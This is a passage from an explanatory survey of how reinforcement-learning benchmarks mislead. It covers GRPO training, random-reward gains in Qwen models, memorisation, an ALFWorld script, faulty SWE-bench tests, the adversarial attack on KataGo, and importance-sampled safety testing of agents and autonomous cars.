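Developers train language models on mathematics, programming and computer tasks in much the same way as the reasoning model was trained to control a robot arm. A high or rising score can also be misleading for these tasks. Random rewards have raised some models' scores almost as much as correct rewards, and a short script can solve a popular benchmark for language-model agents.

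### Training on problems with checkable answers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the usual procedure. The language model is the policy, and on a maths problem each written response is an episode. A program called a verifier compares the final answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For programming tasks, it runs the model's code against tests. In the widely used algorithm GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each response gets an advantage:

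advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards in the group

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all eight responses to a problem are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ceiling and floor effects therefore hamper training as well as evaluation. When a model solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight responses are all correct or all wrong. The share rises to 43% at a success rate of 90%, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%.

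Some algorithms discard such groups. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead makes easy problems harder by starting the model partway through a wrong solution. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training environments that switch to harder tasks once the success rate passes a threshold.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

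Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, asked whether it still matters that a model hasn't seen the test problems before. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's ordinary training set and another copy, the "oracle", on the test set itself. They then compared the two on the test set:

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) ÷ oracle's accuracy

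If the oracle scores 80% and the ordinary model 60%, the gap is 25% of the oracle's score. A gap near zero means training on the test problems brought little or no advantage. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark can no longer distinguish generalisation from pattern matching.

The main models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both date from 2024 and are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (primary-school word problems), DeepScaler (a mixed collection of maths problems) and HeadQA (Spanish medical exams).

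| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Reinforcement on training set | Reinforcement on test set | Gap, reinforcement | Gap, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.00% | 22.45% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 1.07% | 4.75% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | −0.77% | 16.50% |
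| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.49% | 25.00% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% | 32.01% |

In supervised training, the model imitates written answers instead of learning from rewards. The supervised gaps in the table use an ordinary model trained on worked reasoning from a stronger model. For the 3B model on MATH, training on only questions and answers would give a gap of 57%.

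### What a small gap means

The trained models scored only 65% and 74% on MATH and even lower on DeepScaler, so the near-zero gaps are not evidence of an ordinary ceiling effect. The gaps also do not show saturation in the sense used in Akhtar and colleagues' survey of 60 benchmarks, which compared the scores of the leading models.

A small gap may just mean that training changed the model little. An algorithm that left the model unchanged would have a gap of zero on every benchmark. On MATH, reinforcement learning raised the 3B model's score by only 2.4 points, even when the model trained on the test problems. A model that had memorised the answers would have scored close to 100%, so this oracle's score is far below the upper limit.

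On HeadQA, by contrast, training on the ordinary set raised the two models' scores by 12 and 23 points, and the gap was still about half a percent. The models could gain nearly as much from other questions of the same kind as from the test questions. Most researchers would call that good generalisation, at least within one type of exam. The test set also clearly separated the trained models from the untrained ones, so a small gap doesn't prove that a benchmark can't measure progress.

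The comparison with supervised training also has problems. On the same MATH test set, the gap was 0% with one training method and 22% with the other, so the measure depends on the method as well as the benchmark. Supervised training also lowered the 3B model's MATH score from 62% to 31% after training on worked reasoning, and to 40% after training on the test set. On HeadQA, the supervised oracles' scores match the untrained models' to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

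Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with Llama-3-8B, and on three tests of general, medical and logical reasoning. The pattern is therefore robust for models of this size, though its interpretation remains open.

### Harder, unfamiliar and altered problems

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that an overall score would hide. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, then trained a separate 7B model on each level. The five models scored almost the same on average across all levels, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on the easiest level scored 52% and the one trained on the hardest level scored 64%.

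This overstates the difference in skill, because the models were tested on training problems, and the last model had been trained on the hardest ones. On new problems, the same comparison gave 50% and 52.5%. The 3B models differed more, at 32.5% and 47.5%, but their averages differed too (72% and 78.5%). The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 problems per level, so the 15-point difference is about six problems.

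For the second test, they trained models on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested them on five sets of problems that were increasingly different from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.25 points over its untrained version on the most similar set and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. The 3B model went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. Each set had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline in both models' gains across the five sets is better evidence than the final losses.

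In the third test, the problems included a false rule that the model had to follow. One redefined the number of divisors of 12 so that the answer became 5, but the model used the normal rule and answered 6. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3B model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems probably explain little of the drop. But Chen and colleagues give no scores for the models before reinforcement learning, when they may already have had the same weakness.

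### Random rewards

A benchmark score can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the rewards were meant to teach. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and deciding each reward by a coin toss raised it by 21.4.

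A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could mistake a 20-point gain for evidence that the reward works. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from wrong or random rewards, or got worse. Qwen also benefited much less on AIME 2025, a set of contest problems written after the models' training data ended. Rewards that didn't use correct answers changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

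Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened a habit the model already had. The model often wrote its reasoning as Python code without running it. These answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with wrong or random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

In a later version, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO that caps how far the probability of a word can rise in one update. A typical cap is 20% of the current probability, so a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the cap never restricts it. Random updates could therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

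### Memorised answers and other explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem this way.

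Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and found that only correct rewards produced steady improvement on them. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format, since the untrained model did far better without the official chat template.

Two later studies concluded that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) saw scores rise under random rewards even without clipping. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also improved, while a smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test problems, improved less. The researchers propose that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. But the Llama model may have seen MATH-500 as well,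 so its gains don't rule out memorisation.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a cleaner test with newly generated problems. They trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. The earlier version started at 2.5% accuracy and gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which version had written the responses. The later one started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 or 13.7 points. The difference in gains must therefore come from the models themselves.

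The results varied widely between runs. The later version reached 80% in the best of its 16 runs, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. Some training gains evidently come from making an existing ability easier to use.

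These findings also make the Oracle Performance Gap harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Training a model on a test set it has already seen may add little, which would make the gap smaller. Chen, Zhang and colleagues reject this explanation because their trained models beat the untrained ones, but a model that has memorised problems can still improve with training. The small gap for Llama-3-8B on MATH is harder to attribute to memorisation, since the closely related Llama3.1-8B showed little sign of it.

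The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including random or wrong rewards as a control, as Li and colleagues did for offline datasets.

### Household tasks without observations

Language models also learn to act over many steps. A common benchmark is ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent usually receives a description of what it can see and a list of the actions it can take.

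*Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) solved all 134 of the benchmark's unseen games with a script. The script visits places in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually was in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there, and if so carries out a fixed sequence of actions. The script is technically a closed-loop policy, but it uses very little of what it could observe.

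The script doesn't need the description, because the list of possible actions includes taking a bowl from a cabinet only when the bowl is there. A second version that read only the list also solved every game. SMAC's action list similarly leaked information about nearby enemies.

Chen and Chen then tested agents trained with GiGPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. They emptied the descriptions, added false "take" actions to the list, or made 30% of the agents' attempts to handle objects fail.

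| Policy | Normal | Empty descriptions | False actions in list | Both | Failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script reading descriptions | 100% | not tested | 100% | not tested | 33.6% |
| Script reading the list | 100% | unaffected | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% | 87.3% |
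| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% | 67.2% |

The trained 7B agent can use either source of information, so a high score doesn't show which one it relies on. The normal score also doesn't reflect the agent's ability to recover from failed actions. The script beats the agent in the ordinary game but does far worse when actions fail, because it never checks whether they worked. The agent rarely repeats a failed action immediately, but it often notices the failure later and recovers. A version of the script that repeats failed actions solves every game again.

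The agents never encounter false actions or random failures in training, so part of the loss may come from unfamiliarity, as in the modified Atari games. Chen and Chen suggest testing this by training a control agent on the altered games. The agents are also small, and larger current models may use the two sources differently.

Researchers still use ALFWorld to rank training methods. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports a 96.1% success rate for a new method with a 7B model, 5.3 points more than GiGPO. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 340 independent episodes per agent, according to the sample-size formula used earlier. This is more than twice the number of unseen games.

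High scores in one environment also transfer poorly to others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model on ALFWorld, raising its success rate there from 13% to 92%. Its scores in four other environments, including web shopping and a crafting game, rose by only 4.9 points on average. Within ALFWorld, however, training on easy tasks alone raised success on hard tasks from 8% to 82%.

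### Faulty tests in software tasks

For stronger agents that write software, part of the apparent headroom can come from faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The tasks that models often failed made up about 27.6% of the total, and OpenAI found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them.

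Those faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the real headroom was about 3 points instead of 19. OpenAI also found that problems and solutions had leaked into models' training data. An agent that has memorized the original solution can pass even a faulty test, so a score above 84% could partly reflect memorization.

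## Deliberate searches for failures: board games and driving

Researchers who alter a game or a kitchen scene by hand have to guess what might break the agent. A search program automates the guessing by trying many situations, learning which ones are likely to cause a failure, and focusing its tests on those. Such searches have found failures that random testing would almost certainly have missed, including a way to beat superhuman Go programs. But they can also find failures too rare or artificial to matter, so it helps to know how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

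### Why random tests miss rare failures

If an agent fails in one episode in 100,000, a tester who picks episodes at random needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, by the 3/n rule.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied the problem in two simulated tasks. In one, a car drives along a randomly generated racetrack and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls. They trained five agents for each task. The median humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and fell about once in 110,000, so a random test with a good chance of finding a single fall would have taken longer than the training.

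### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A strong agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for training a network to predict its failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They trained a network to estimate the probability of failure from the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

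The search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Ranking thousands of poses takes much less time than simulating them. The table shows the median number of episodes until the first failure.

| Task | Random testing | Search | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
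| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor also needs training. With training time included, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related situations. The predicted probabilities can be far off as long as they rank the poses correctly. If the network overestimates every risk tenfold, the search still picks the same poses. A simpler method, rerunning the exact starts that had led to failures in training, often beat random testing on the humanoid. But it found no failures for one of the five humanoids, because the agent had learned to handle those starts and still failed from others.

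Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training, to find the most reliable. After 500,000 random episodes split among them, 36 versions had never fallen and tied at a perfect score. The deliberate search largely removed this ceiling effect. With the same number of episodes, it found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. The last version wasn't the safest, since reliability went up and down during training.

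### Estimating how often failures happen

A test that concentrates on risky situations exaggerates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each episode a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ wₜcₜ, with wₜ = p(xₜ) ÷ q(xₜ)

Here n is the number of episodes, and cₜ is 1 if the agent fails in episode t and 0 otherwise. The starting situation xₜ has probability p(xₜ) in normal use and q(xₜ) in the test.

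Suppose one episode in 1,000 normally starts on ice, and a tester raises that share to one in two. An icy episode then has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. If the agent fails in 100 of 500 icy episodes and in none of the 500 others, the raw failure rate is 10%. The weighted estimate is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one failure in 5,000 episodes.

The estimate is correct on average for any choice of q, as long as the test can include every situation in which the agent might fail. The choice of q affects how many episodes an accurate estimate requires. Uesato and colleagues proved that the best q multiplies the normal probability of each situation by the square root of its failure risk. A situation that is 100 times as risky as another should therefore appear ten times as often, relative to its normal frequency.

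Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes with their imperfect predictor to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 random episodes. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. These reductions, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are far smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first one. If the predictor rates a dangerous pose as safe, the test will seldom include it, and the estimate will usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

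### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Go programmers measure the size of this search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, so matches against people can no longer show whether one version is better than another.

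Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search could use the copy's network to predict the copy's move in any position. Because the adversary started from random play, Wang and colleagues first matched it with early, weak versions of KataGo, then with stronger ones as it began to win.

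The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer play. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which exploited a more serious weakness. The table shows the second adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule.

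| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical defence.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

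The adversary loses even to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single ability scale of the kind used in chess cannot represent these results, and a rating based on ordinary opponents does not reveal KataGo's weakness.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including with a nine-stone handicap in the bot's favour. A human professional given that handicap could beat practically any opponent. Other players later used the strategy against several other leading programs.

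A July 2026 match helps show the scale of this result. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, according to *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). But Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours per game, plus extra time. In the second game, Shin planned to simplify the position early and protect his lead. The best human player thus needed a two-stone advantage to win by more ordinary means, while someone who knew KataGo's weakness could give it nine stones and still win.

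### Defences for Go programs

After Wang and colleagues published the attack, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of the program's training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each defended program.

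One of the other two defences was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table's last column compares the computing power used to train the adversary with that used to train the program.

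| Defence | Visits per move | Won by the new adversary | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first two defences lowered the adversaries' win rates but did not remove the weakness. All the adversaries in the table still won by capturing rings, which varied in size or in the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs didn't generalise from one to another.

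Another adversary was trained against an earlier version of KataGo whose training had included ring positions. It won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more. Similarly, an adversary that had not been exposed to the nine rounds of training beat the final program 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

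The adversary used more than four times as much computing power as the transformer program it beat, so the result doesn't show that the attack takes little computing power. It does show that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that faces only opponents that evaluate positions as it does may never learn to judge such positions correctly.

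They also found that defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences. A defence that stops recorded attacks may therefore still fail against a new adversary. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The network substantially reduced the attack's estimated chance of success, from 70% to 24%, but it was tested on 24 games from the original study, all of which came from a known attack.

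Some players believe the weakness remains. Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported the remark, which is not evidence from a controlled test of current programs.

### Worst-case opponents in other games

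In game theory, an agent's exploitability is its vulnerability to a perfectly prepared opponent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount that each player could gain by switching to the best possible reply to the others' strategies. It is zero only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by switching.

In small games, a computer can work out the best reply exactly. For games such as Connect Four, a solver can also check individual moves. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) uses a solver this way and distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means making an optimal move in every legal position. In a game as large as Go, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a stronger adversary might do better.

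Searches don't always find a weakness as large as KataGo's. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained opponents against Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The opponents earned about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly trained for 10,000 steps, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly probably became harder to exploit, but the opponents used small networks and may have missed weaknesses that a more thorough search would find.

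A search can also vary the situation instead of the opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for varied situations in which an agent does badly. It doesn't require training an opponent and works with any type of agent.

### Testing cars at dangerous moments

Average driving scores are close to the ceiling because most driving is uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. At that rate, 99.98% of 100-mile trips end without a crash. For a driver who crashes ten times as often, the figure is still 99.8%.

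Feng and colleagues first trained the simulated cars around a self-driving car to cause as many crashes as possible. Standard reinforcement learning made no progress because hardly any of its data came from moments when a crash was possible. When they trained only on those moments and discarded the other 99.3% of time steps, the surrounding cars learned to cause crashes, for instance by boxing the self-driving car in.

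To estimate how often crashes would happen in normal traffic, they built a second test environment. In it, the surrounding cars drive like the people in recorded traffic nearly all the time. At critical moments, the most dangerous car makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability that the environment has learned. Each test then gets a weight:

weight = product over all time steps of (probability of the cars' moves in normal traffic ÷ probability in the test)

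If a driver would normally cut in at one in 10,000 such moments but does so at one in ten during the test, a crash after that move counts as a thousandth of a crash.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the self-driving car crashed about once every 310 drives in this environment and about once every 6.3 million drives in normal simulated traffic. The raw crash rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high, but after weighting, it agreed with the rate from normal traffic within the margins of error.

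The table shows how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. With random traffic, this means waiting for about 30 crashes.

| Test | Normal traffic | Added danger | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
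| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on an empty test track and reacted to simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues could check the two-lane result against 234 million simulated drives in normal traffic, but a similar check for the real car would take over 20 million drives. Weighted estimates can also be inaccurate. When Feng and colleagues trained the environment on tests generated by its own current policy, it underestimated the crash rate, so they used a fixed policy to collect the training data.

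The estimates also depend on the recorded traffic. If people cut in more often than the recordings show, the estimated crash rate will be too low, no matter how many tests the car completes. The study varied the traffic and the road layout but not other conditions such as weather.

### nuPlan and interPlan

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners, the software that decides where a car should go next. One of the leaders was PDM-Closed, a planner from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) that follows hand-written rules rather than learning from data. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) reports that PDM-Closed got a nearly perfect score on nuPlan even though it only follows the centre of its lane and can't change lanes. Its score was therefore no evidence that it could drive in ordinary traffic, where a car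 sometimes has to go around an obstacle.

The same paper introduced interPlan, which adds road users, obstacles or new destinations to nuPlan's scenarios. The leading planners, both rule-based and learned, had serious trouble with these changes. Like the unit tests in Overcooked, the scenarios come from people's ideas about what might go wrong, not from an automatic search.

*RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a score of 74 out of 100 on interPlan for a planner that combines rules with a language model. Its rule-based part alone nearly doubled the previous best score for rule-based planners, partly because it can change lanes and relax some rules when the car is stuck. The interPlan scenarios evidently require abilities that nuPlan's did not. But interPlan doesn't weight its scenarios by how often they occur, so the score can't be converted into a crash rate or a number of failures per mile.

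### When a failure found by search matters

An agent's failures may hardly matter in practice if they are very rare or arise only in artificial situations. The falls that Uesato and colleagues found are hard to dismiss as artificial, because their search drew starting poses from the same range as the ordinary test. The falls happen in only about one in 110,000 episodes, but a company whose robots completed a million such episodes a day would see about nine falls daily. The harm each failure does matters too. If one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million safe miles, a car that crashes once in 50 million miles does more harm than good.

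In Go, the frequency of failures depends on the opponent. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. A failure rate measured in ordinary games would have been close to zero, but once the strategy was public, that rate no longer applied to opponents who had learned it. Importance sampling can't solve this problem because it relies on how often each situation occurs in normal use, which opponents can change deliberately. For a program that plays people who want to win, the result against a trained adversary can be more relevant than the average result.

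In games with hidden information, some failures are unavoidable. Fog of War chess, for example, hides most of the opponent's pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) notes that even a very weak player has some chance of beating its superhuman agent, Obscuro, by playing one particular sequence of moves. Obscuro runs this risk because its strategy is designed to do well against strong opponents, so a single loss is not evidence of a flaw.

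A search can also create situations where no agent can succeed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested this in a cooperative coin-collecting game. When an agent's partner aimed only to lower the shared score, the partner stopped collecting coins and every agent, good or bad, scored zero. When the partner also had to play sensibly, the search found real weaknesses and could separate robust agents from fragile ones.

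Tseng and colleagues propose a test for telling such cases apart. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the agent. If the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the failure counts as the agent's own. KataGo's losses meet this standard because an amateur could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it in time.

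## How to choose scenario difficulty

A deliberate search can find scenarios where an agent fails, but a benchmark also needs scenarios that some agents pass. The scenarios should distinguish between current methods, leave room for later methods to improve, be solvable, and require the ability the benchmark is meant to test. These aims can conflict, because scenarios hard enough for next year's agents may be too hard for every current agent. A harder scenario also isn't necessarily a better test of the intended ability, as the StarCraft maps showed.

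### Fixed tiers

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tests safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns reward while keeping safety violations, such as collisions, below a limit. It sorts its scenarios into three tiers. Most existing methods should be able to learn a reasonable policy in the lowest tier, while the highest should leave plenty of room for improvement. The tiers get harder in different ways depending on the task. In Point Goal, higher tiers have smaller goals and more hazards. In Spider Lift, each tier requires a walking robot to keep one more leg off the ground.

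The higher tiers were harder on average, but not for every method. Seven safe learning methods stayed within the cost limit in 75% of tasks in the lowest tier, 63% in the middle one and 61% in the highest. Among them, CRPO fell from 75% to 38%, while FOCOPS rose from 75% to 88%. PPOLag stayed within the limit on every task in the upper two tiers but didn't earn high rewards. An agent can keep its cost low by attempting little, so a designer has to check reward and cost together.

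Tiers also depend on how well the methods used to set them were tuned. On the task Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81 by changing one PPO setting. StarCraft's "super hard" maps became easy in much the same way.

### Adjustable terrain for walking robots

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, used adjustable numbers instead of tiers. They trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk over uneven ground. Eight parameters describe each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. A difficulty setting d, between 0 and 1, moves all eight towards flat ground:

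terrain at difficulty d = flat terrain + d × (full terrain − flat terrain)

At d = 0.25, a 4 cm step becomes a 1 cm step. The researchers also scaled every length to the robot's size. An episode succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling.

The comparison covered fourteen curricula, which are rules for choosing the terrains an agent trains on. The learning algorithm was always PPO. In the table, "random training" means training on terrains drawn from the full range.

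| Robot | Random training, d = 0.25 | All fourteen curricula, d = 0.25 | Best curriculum, d = 0.5 | Best curriculum, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 70.3–91.2% | 84.9% | 43.5% |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 24.6–64.0% | 50.8% | 19.1% |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 0.2–34.1% | 17.1% | 4.4% |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 20.9–60.1% | 29.2% | 5.0% |
| Spot | 14.9% | 14.1–17.9% | 7.5% | at most 5.0% |

Gilewicz and colleagues set the terrain ranges using only the robot W01-TEK, so that random terrains would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable. With random training, W01-TEK succeeded 84.5% of the time at quarter difficulty. The other four robots succeeded 14.9% to 34.9% of the time, although they had trained for more than three times as many steps. The setting d measures how far a terrain is from flat ground, but how hard the terrain is also depends on the robot.

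At full difficulty, no curriculum exceeded a 5.0% success rate on Go2, Barkour or Spot. An episode with a 5% chance of success is as uninformative as one with a 95% chance, so making the terrain this hard only replaced a possible ceiling effect with a floor effect.

Some of those terrains may be impossible. To check, the researchers counted a terrain as solvable if any of the 70 policies trained for that robot crossed it at least once in four attempts, and then measured success in separate attempts. Judging by the scores, roughly half of the full-difficulty terrains met this standard for Go2 and Barkour. Even on those, the best curriculum succeeded less than 9% of the time. The standard is lenient, because a terrain with a 1% chance of success per attempt would meet it 94% of the time over 280 attempts. A terrain that fails the standard may still be possible, because these policies can't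 see the ground and one that could might cross it.

The choice of curriculum matters for Spot, but the differences were hard to see on random terrains at quarter difficulty, where all fourteen curricula were within 3.8 points of each other. On a separate set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches and other structured terrains, their success rates ranged from 8.0% to 23.2%.

The scoring also had a hidden ceiling. In each episode the robot follows walking commands, some of which involve turning. Even a robot that followed them perfectly would cover the required distance in only about 70% of episodes for Go1 and about 62% for Spot. The best curriculum's 64.0% on Go1 therefore leaves about six points of headroom rather than 36.

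### Learnability and regret

The best difficulty for training can differ from the difficulty of the test. On Go1, policies trained on terrains from the full difficulty range solved 3.9% of such terrains, while policies trained at a tenth of that difficulty solved 13.2% of them, presumably because they succeeded often enough to learn.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, choose training scenarios by their learnability:

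learnability = p(1 − p)

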